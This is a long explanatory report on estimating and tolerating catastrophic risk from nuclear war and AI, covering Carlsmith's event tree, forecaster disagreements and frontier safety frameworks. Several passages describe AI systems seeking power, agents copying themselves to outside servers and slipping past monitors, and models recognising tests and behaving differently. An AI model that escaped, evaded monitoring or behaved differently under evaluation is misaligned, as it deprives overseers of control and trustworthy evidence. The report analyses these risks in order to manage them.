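No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is reassuring, but 81 years is too short a record to narrow down the annual risk much. If the annual chance of use had been 3.7%, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no use in that time. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use by 2100 would be 94%. The record is also what one would expect if the risk were almost nil.

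Near misses add some information about the risk of nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose historians agreed on ten episodes of that gravity in 80 years. The annual risk would have been about 0.13% if each episode had a 1% chance of ending in war, and about 1.3% if each had a 10% chance. Historians can disagree about which episodes to count, and nobody can rerun them to see how many would have led to war. It is also unclear whether a near miss should raise or lower the estimate, because each one shows both that something failed and that something else prevented war.

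Estimators therefore rely on experts, who disagree. Willis and his co-authors report published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to over 80%. They add that human decisions can change the risk quickly. A careful estimate made during a period of arms control may be badly out of date a few years later.

### AI: Carlsmith's argument as an event tree

Estimating the risk from AI requires breaking the problem into steps and judging each one. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming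 the earlier ones are true.

The table sets this out as an event tree, with the running product and the chance that events stop at each step.

| Premise | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far | Chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
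| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's final estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe is about 5%. He gives a higher probability, 8.1% (in the row above), to futures in which AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but do not permanently disempower people.

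The tree also shows where work would help. Halving the third figure, for instance through better methods of training safe systems, would halve the final risk if nothing else changed.

The final figure is sensitive to the probabilities behind it. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could be confident that their judgement on questions like these was accurate to within ten points. Larger differences at each step compound into much larger differences in the result. Two people who assigned 0.5 and 0.2 to each of six steps might think they disagreed only moderately, but their final figures would be 1.6% and 0.006%, which differ by a factor of about 240.

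Carlsmith reports that his estimate of existential risk from AI ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

### Whether splitting an event into steps biases the answer

Some critics think that arguments with many steps produce estimates that are too low. People rarely assign any single premise a probability as high as 98%, so each additional premise lowers the overall estimate. They also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when judging later ones. And the catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if someone with no strong incentive built a dangerous system out of curiosity.

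Mathematically, the most serious problem is failing to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating the later ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. The true answer is about 27%, or 17 times higher, because every step is likely in a careless world. Each estimate should therefore assume that the earlier steps have happened, which gives 50% for the first step, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest.

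Carlsmith accepts that these biases exist and treats his result as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that his premises miss. But he replies that using few steps creates the opposite problem, because a single question such as "will AI cause a catastrophe?" makes it easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent. A better test would give the short and long versions to different people.

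In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that averages are misleading when the probabilities of the steps leading to it are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If there is a 90% chance that the real risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the average is about 3%, though the risk is 3% in neither case. Anyone deciding how much to spend on protection needs the average, because the bad case accounts for nearly all the expected harm. But the average doesn't show how valuable it would be to find out which case is real.

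### The published estimates side by side

Many published figures come from individuals. The most quoted are in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years.

The largest group exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They asked both groups for separate estimates of the risk of catastrophe, using the 10% threshold, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

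| Risk | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe within about a century | Median superforecaster (2022): over 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 30 | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 9.05% |

Ord also gave climate change 1 in 1,000.

The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters'. For catastrophe from any cause, the experts' median was 20%, a little over twice the superforecasters' 9%, according to the organisers' post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

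The table's two columns measure different things, so their figures can't be compared directly. Ord's nuclear figure is 40 times lower than the superforecasters', but this needn't be a disagreement, because a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions who would eventually rebuild. For AI, Ord's figure is the higher one. Part of that gap may also come from definitions, since Ord counts a permanent loss of human power even if nobody dies, and the tournament's questions did not.

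Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives Ord's total as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100 and compares it with the tournament's extinction figures, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, a wider category. The post also suggests why participants thought AI was more likely than other risks to cause extinction. Some people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system might deliberately hunt down survivors.

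A newer expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), reports forecasts from May and June 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10% of humanity but asks about two futures. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow one, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
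|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates aren't directly comparable to the 12% from 2022, because each assumes a particular pace of AI progress. Someone who considered only the rapid and slow futures, and gave the rapid one a 25% chance, would arrive at an overall estimate of 4%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid future and roughly 30% in the slow one. Much of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is could therefore come from disagreement about how fast it will advance.

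Forecasters thought AI was far more likely to cause a smaller disaster than human extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Although the two groups disagreed about the risk of extinction, both thought AI would probably do serious harm.

### Why the forecasters did not converge

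Participants in the 2022 tournament had incentives to share their best arguments and discussed them for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists and the other participants did not materially change each other's views. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a follow-up project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

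By Bayes' theorem, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not to move from 0.12% to 20%. Hardly anything that happens in a few months is that informative. For example, the concerned group expects models to deceive their testers, but sceptics can expect this too and still think that people will fix the problem in time.

The groups also weighed types of evidence differently, as Lohn (2026) summarises in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The concerned group gave weight to cases in which more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several logical steps. The sceptics thought sweeping changes usually happen slowly and doubted that such arguments were very useful, so more arguments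 of this kind won't settle the disagreement.

Neither superforecasters nor experts have a record that proves them right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. Experts know more about AI, but many chose the subject because it worried them, as Carlsmith says of himself and most of the people he discusses the subject with. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so neither group faces the usual penalty for overconfidence.

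### What RAND left without a number

In the first official American assessment, Willis and colleagues gave a single figure for a hazard only where the evidence allowed.

| Hazard | What they gave for likelihood |
|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption every 15,000 years |
| Asteroids and comets | A globally devastating impact about every 10 million years |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C |
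| Nuclear war | Only the range of existing estimates, negligible to over 80% |
| Pandemics | No figure, only the factors that raise or lower the risk |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

Some researchers explain that evidence is sparse for most of these risks, and that even carefully structured expert surveys would probably fall short where a risk is very new or poorly understood. They also object to using probabilities as the main way to compare such different processes, because they think the comparison would hide more than it revealed.

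The report examines the same questions for every hazard: how it could unfold, what might reduce it, how good the evidence is, and how it could affect human life, ecosystems, social stability and people's capabilities. It also warns that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean low probability, so it would be a mistake for officials to read "deeply uncertain" as "unlikely".

This choice was defensible, but it leaves Congress with an official estimate of how often to expect a supereruption, which it can do almost nothing to prevent, and no official estimate for AI or pandemics, where policy could make a difference. Officials will still spend money on all of these risks, and the amounts will imply some view of how likely each one is.

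### Bringing risk modelling to AI

Some researchers are trying to build the kind of model for AI that reactor engineers use. Koessler and Schuett reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). They doubt that fault trees and event trees are enough on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve political and economic interactions as well as broken components. One of the techniques they recommend most strongly is the Delphi method, which collects and combines forecasts from experts and lets them take part anonymously. This can reduce the influence of the most outspoken expert, but the forecasts are still limited by what the experts collectively know.

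*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI developers' published estimates for mostly measuring what a model can do. A risk estimate also needs a causal path from the system to the harm and a likelihood for each step.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million long tasks a year, and in one task out of 100,000 an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server. That makes ten attempts a year. If the agents are skilled enough to succeed 60% of the time without monitoring, and monitoring stops 95% of those successes, the developer should expect 0.3 escapes a year.

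If the next model's skill rose to 90%, the figure would become 0.45. If skill stayed the same but the agents tried ten times as often, it would become 3. A company that published only the skill score would leave out how often the agents try, which matters more in this example.

Touzet and colleagues find that much of the literature neglects how the steps depend on each other, and the example shows why this is a mistake. A model that is better at escaping may also be better at hiding. If the improved model got past the monitors half the time, the expected number of escapes would rise from 0.3 to 4.5, not to 0.45.

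Researchers who compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, found that all of them combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees about particular events. For example, a regulator might require a reactor to withstand a certain pipe break, however unlikely the break is. AI developers can't yet offer many such guarantees, because they train models rather than design their internal workings part by part. Good probability estimates therefore matter more for AI than for other industries, but there is less to base them on.

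Even a careful model covers only the routes to catastrophe that someone has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI the relevant events can't all be listed, so there is no complete set of outcomes to divide the probability among. It proposes constructing catastrophic scenarios systematically before assigning losses and probabilities to them. This should uncover routes that analysts had overlooked, but it doesn't show how many are still missing.

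### Expressing uncertainty without a single probability

Lohn thinks a single percentage mixes up two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank.

- The evidence that a star will come up is one face in six, or 17%. He calls this Belief.
- Four faces might have stars, since only two certainly don't. That is 67%, which he calls Plausibility.
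- Someone who has to name a probability might say 33%, because one in three of the visible faces has a star.

The difference between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, which here is 50%. If you turned over the other three faces, Belief and Plausibility would be equal.

For AI, Lohn suggests that experts state three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance. The implied probability is C ÷ (C + N). An expert who says "25%" might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a confident estimate of a well-understood risk. The expert could also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which gives the same 25% but reflects almost no knowledge of the risk.

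He applies this to figures of 25% and 0.1%, which apparently come from the same two groups that gave 20% and 0.12% above. The groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and still give probabilities 250 times apart if the sceptics were much surer of the case against it. The organisers could check this in any future survey by asking both groups how strong they consider the evidence on each side.

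The method becomes problematic when an analyst has to combine experts' estimates. In another of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and an independent one is 20% certain. If the rest of each estimate reflects pure ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because two separate pieces of evidence support catastrophe and none opposes it. If each expert instead assigns the rest to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief drops to between 3% and 4%, depending on which of two standard formulas the analyst uses. Lohn admits that the choice of formula can produce strange results, and that people have less practice with these quantities than with ordinary probabilities.

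Someone who must make a single decision today can only act on one number, as a defender of ordinary probability could point out. But a company that can delay a release for six months should want to know whether its 25% is a settled estimate or a guess that one good experiment might overturn. Lohn's questions take almost no effort to add to a survey, so they seem worth asking even if nobody uses the formulas.

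### When to refuse a number

Some critics would go further and keep these estimates out of government altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that we can't estimate the odds of extinction from AI using past events, because nothing similar has happened, and that we have no theory from which to calculate them. On this view, a government that restricts people's activities owes them a justification they can check, and a guess expressed as a percentage isn't one. Carlsmith argues that numbers are better than vague phrases such as "significant risk", which hide disagreements, and that our actions amount to bets on the future whether or not we state the odds.

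Both positions are reasonable, for different uses. A numerical estimate helps researchers find out where they disagree. It is much weaker as the sole basis for a law, especially if the law would be justified at a probability of 10% but not at 1%, and competent people hold both estimates.

Often a decision doesn't need a precise estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, each doing $10 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if the chance of such a catastrophe is above 0.1%. The tournament's experts and superforecasters could all support it even if they agreed on nothing else, since even the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% is just above that threshold. Officials can calculate the break-even figure first and ask for a forecast only if informed people's estimates fall on both sides of it.

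Decision-makers should reject any probability estimate that comes without a date and a definition of the harm, because they can't tell what it is a probability of. They should also reject an estimate if another equally sensible method would give one that reversed their decision.

False precision is usually easy to detect once someone looks for it. The tournament's median of 2.13% has two decimal places, although the experts' median was almost six times as high. Another sign is an estimate that changes from day to day, as Carlsmith's did, or when someone divides the question differently. False precision is hardest to spot in a product of several guesses, because the exact arithmetic makes the answer look more reliable than any of the guesses behind it.

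## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

A risk estimate leads to a decision only once someone has chosen how much risk to accept. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that an organization has decided to accept. American reactor regulators express it as a probability, climate scientists as a total amount of emissions, and laboratories, less directly, as grades of containment. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require stronger safeguards.

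### Reactors: a limit on probability

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals that limit the risk from reactor accidents relative to the risks people already face. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer in the surrounding area. The average American then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the first goal allows a reactor to add about 5 in 10 million.

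An engineer can't easily check a cooling pump against a figure like that. The Commission therefore also uses subsidiary figures of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. If such a release happened once in 100,000 years and gave a nearby resident a 5% chance of dying, the resident's annual risk would be 5 in 10 million, which meets the goal.

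About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. If the risk at each one matched the core damage figure, we would expect one core damage accident roughly every 23 years. The actual record is slightly worse, with three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or 1.5 per 10,000. Societies can accept this because the harm is limited. A melted core can bankrupt a company and empty a district for decades, but the rest of the world carries on, and engineers learn from what went wrong.

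Ziosi and colleagues report that British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. For example, if a cheap filter would cut a plant's risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, the British rule would give the operator a reason to buy it. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 would not, because the plant already meets it.

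### Carbon: a cumulative budget

Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, so climate scientists can convert a temperature limit into a budget for future emissions. They also have to choose a probability of staying within the limit, because they don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave these budgets for limiting warming to 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2020.

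| Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Budget, billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Years at 40 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 12.5 |
| 67% | 400 | 10 |
| 83% | 300 | 7.5 |

Planning around the 500 billion tonnes means accepting an even chance of missing the target. At 40 billion tonnes a year, emissions from 2020 to the end of 2026 come to 280 billion tonnes, nearly all of the budget for an 83% chance of meeting it.

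A carbon budget shows why delay matters, since every tonne emitted this year leaves less for later. But governments have never agreed how to divide the budget, so it could run out even if every country met its own target under the Paris Agreement. Total risk from AI could likewise exceed a tolerable level if each developer chose its own acceptable risk and nobody added them up.

### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

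American laboratories use four biosafety levels. Staff can handle harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench at level 1. Tuberculosis bacteria usually require level 3, where air flows inward so that germs don't drift out. Ebola requires level 4, where people wear pressurised suits or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets.

To choose a biosafety level, a laboratory starts with the pathogen's risk group, which reflects how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether treatments exist. It then considers the planned work, because growing a large culture is more dangerous than testing one blood sample. The laboratory must have the right equipment and follow the right procedures, but it doesn't have to estimate how often a pathogen would escape.

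In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. Anthropic said it had loosely modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. More capable models would require higher levels, with stronger protection against misuse and theft.

The borrowed system worked for the lower levels. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to develop better classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and that it activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The company had left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

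But the analogy is imperfect, because a model's risk is harder to establish than a pathogen's. A pathogen's risk group is based on known properties, such as the share of infected people who die, and the pathogen can't change these in response to being tested. A developer has to work out a new model's abilities from tests, and the model may recognise the tests and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Public health bodies also publish standard classifications of pathogens, whereas an AI developer usually classifies its own model.

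The AI and biosafety scales also differ at the top. Engineers already know how to build a level 4 laboratory, but a RAND report on protecting model weights, cited by Anthropic, found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". A rule that requires stronger containment at each level can't be followed once it requires containment that nobody knows how to build.

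The first version of Anthropic's policy used the same term for models and for safeguards. In October 2024 the company separated the two, much as laboratories distinguish a pathogen's risk group from the biosafety level of the work. In 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about its models' safety.

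### Capability thresholds and what they leave out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- **Novel weapons.** A model could replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
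- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on a model and give it wide access, and it is capable enough that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that thresholds like these use capability as a stand-in for risk. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it. The same model could become more dangerous if a skilled terrorist group took an interest in it.

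*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection, so that when a model exceeds a certain danger score, its safeguards must reach a certain protection score. Setting any two of the risk tolerance, the danger threshold and the protection threshold determines the third.

Suppose 200 groups a year seriously try to build a weapon with a model's help, and without safeguards the model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. That makes 0.2 extra attacks a year. A developer that tolerates 0.002 extra attacks a year must stop 99% of the attempts. If its next model raised each group's chance by 1 in 200, the developer would have to stop 99.8%. A developer whose best safeguards stop 99% could therefore release the first model but not the second. Without a stated tolerance, it would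 know that the second model was five times as dangerous but could not tell whether stopping 99% was enough.

### From a limit for the world to a limit for each developer

Suppose ten AI developers each adopted the reactor figure of 1 in 10,000 per year, but for an irreversible global catastrophe. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one over a century would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(10 × 100) ≈ 9.5%

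A frequency that is tolerable for reactor core damage is much harder to accept for an existential catastrophe, because no one would be left to learn from the first one, or survivors would have no way to apply the lessons.

It makes more sense to start from a limit for the whole world and work backwards. If society accepts a total probability L over T years and there are n developers, each one's annual probability p must satisfy:

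p ≤ 1 − (1 − L)^(1 ÷ (n × T))

For small limits this is very close to L ÷ (n × T), which gives the following figures.

| Limit for the world over the whole period | Ten developers, 100 years | Twenty developers, 100 years | Ten developers, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1 million |

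When a new company joins, the existing ones have to become safer to keep their combined risk within the same limit. No company can work out its share alone, because it doesn't control how many others there are. The last column applies if AI is a transition risk that lasts a decade. Someone who expects a short period of danger can allow a higher annual risk for the same total over the whole period.

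Developers who train their models in similar ways might all make the same mistake. Their failures would then tend to happen together, and the total risk would be lower than the formula gives. Dividing the limit equally would still be safe, though stricter than necessary.

No developer could show from experience that it met these limits. To be 95% confident that its annual risk is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Ten developers with the same risk, pooling their records, would each need 30,000 years. Even the reactor industry doesn't have enough history to confirm 1 in 10,000 this way, so it relies on analysing individual failures. AI developers would have to do the same, with less knowledge of how their systems work than reactor engineers have of theirs.

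### How the companies' frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting each other's practices.

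Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't define a tolerance for loss of control. No company sets a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

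Companies' protections were weakest against loss of control, where they had a median score of 6% for the processes meant to show that a model is safe. They mostly described research they intended to do. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the other three scored 10% or less.

These scores need some care. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which also produced their benchmark, the framework by Campos and colleagues. A company that disagreed with that framework would score badly. The study also assessed written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it promises. Other assessors have ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta, for instance, while this study put Meta one point ahead. The finding on risk tolerance is less open to doubt, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

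Some governments have begun to give these documents legal force. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Code of Practice expects developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, so that they plan ahead. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The threat of fines makes companies' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

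### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company didn't lower any of its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap.

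Whether this argument is right depends on how developers affect one another. Suppose a careful company carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival carries 1%. If the careful company stops, the total is 1%. If it continues and its safety research halves the rival's risk, the total falls to about 0.6%. But if its competition makes the rival hurry and raises the rival's risk to 1.5%, the total becomes about 1.6%. Anthropic's policy assumes the helpful effect is larger, but nobody has measured either effect.

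The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic makes no such commitment for a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

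Critics saw the change as a broken promise. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the old policy was worded as unconditional, so making it depend on competitors was a very large change. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but a commitment gives outsiders little protection if the company can remove it when it becomes hard to keep.

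On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It said that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Either way, a company with no general duty to pause chose to slow down. This is some evidence that it will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the delay from its policy or insisted on it.

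### Who has to prove what

In the United States, a company that wants to run a reactor must first convince the regulator that it is safe, and it can't run the reactor if the evidence is inconclusive. A laboratory must likewise assess a dangerous pathogen before working with it. For fossil fuels, the burden of proof has mostly fallen on those who want limits, even though governments agreed in 1992 that scientific uncertainty was no reason to postpone action against serious damage. Natural pandemics don't arise from a project that someone needs permission to start, so health officials have to justify the cost of preparing for them. States with nuclear weapons don't have to prove to anyone else that their arsenals are safe.

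AI rules differ on whether a system must be cleared before release. California's law requires developers to publish their plans but not to get approval for a model. China's regulators require providers of many public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before release. However, Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

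The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with AI. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Given this evidence, a model could not be released if developers had to prove it was safe, but it could be if governments had to prove it was dangerous.

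A safety case requires the developer to show, through a structured argument backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer might argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses a similar structure of numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe misalignment running throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and another is that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

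Readers can interpret these phrases very differently. A reader who took them to mean 5% and 60% would conclude that there was a 2% chance of severe misalignment with nothing to prevent the harm, while one who took them to mean 1% and 70% would get 0.3%. Both could agree with every claim in the report and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

Developers have begun to ask for this scrutiny to start earlier. OpenAI has called for safety cases before training. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators to have the power to block either. Earlier assessment would help because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. But a case made before training has to rely on predictions about a system that doesn't exist yet. Campos and colleagues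 think developers can still do much of the work at that stage, including setting the tolerance, modelling the risks and predicting which protections they will need.

Support for regulation in general doesn't settle who would bear the burden of proof. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's systems. Under such a law, uncertainty about a system's risks would favour releasing it.

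### Whether to state a limit that nobody can measure

Campos and colleagues argue that every developer already has a risk tolerance, whether it states one or not. Releasing a model with certain safeguards shows that the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Stating the tolerance as a figure lets others challenge it and makes it obvious if the company later relaxes it. They would prefer regulators to set the figure through a democratic process, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The argument for this is strong because most of the people exposed to an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers or shareholders.

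The opposing view is that a limit gives false comfort if nobody can measure the risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. A company might announce a risk limit of 1 in a million, ask its own staff for estimates, and report that it had met the limit. Officials might then relax, even though they had learned only that the company's staff thought the risk was low. A vague promise to be careful would be less likely to mislead them, because it would not look like a measurement.

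Both sides have a point, and a regulator can meet much of the objection by requiring the pessimistic end of an estimate to fall below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a developer's best estimate is 1 in a million, but the true figure could plausibly be 100 times higher. The pessimistic figure is then 1 in 10,000, so the model fails. The developer could respond by reducing either the danger or the uncertainty, and both would be useful. The European Code already requires a safety margin for uncertain tests and safeguards, though Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

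This doesn't work if nobody can agree on the pessimistic figure. Simple rules are then more dependable, such as the safety engineering principle that no single failure should cause loss of life. An AI equivalent might be that no single employee or AI system can switch off the monitoring. An inspector could check this in an afternoon without estimating any probabilities.

### How thresholds fail

A company can change a risk threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic originally planned to require stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer make them compulsory. Anthropic said the abilities it had first described didn't justify requiring them. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April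 2026 and again in July, while its models took on more of its research.

The July revision shows how much can depend on the wording. Suppose AI tools double the speed of progress while other problems, such as a chip shortage, halve it, so progress continues at its old rate. Anthropic decided this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without speeding up. The reasoning is sensible, but half of that progress would still depend on the tools, and progress could double as soon as the shortage ended.

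Changes like this can be honest corrections, and Anthropic publishes its reasons. Other developers have explained less. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had removed the example of doubled progress from one threshold, leaving only a reference to "substantially accelerating" progress. To distinguish a correction from a retreat, outsiders could ask the developer to assess its latest model under both the old and new wording. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should have to justify the change before releasing the model.

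The risk a limit allows can also grow without anyone rewriting the limit. Some companies judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors already offer. If each release may add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases in a row can follow the rule and still multiply the risk by about 2.6.

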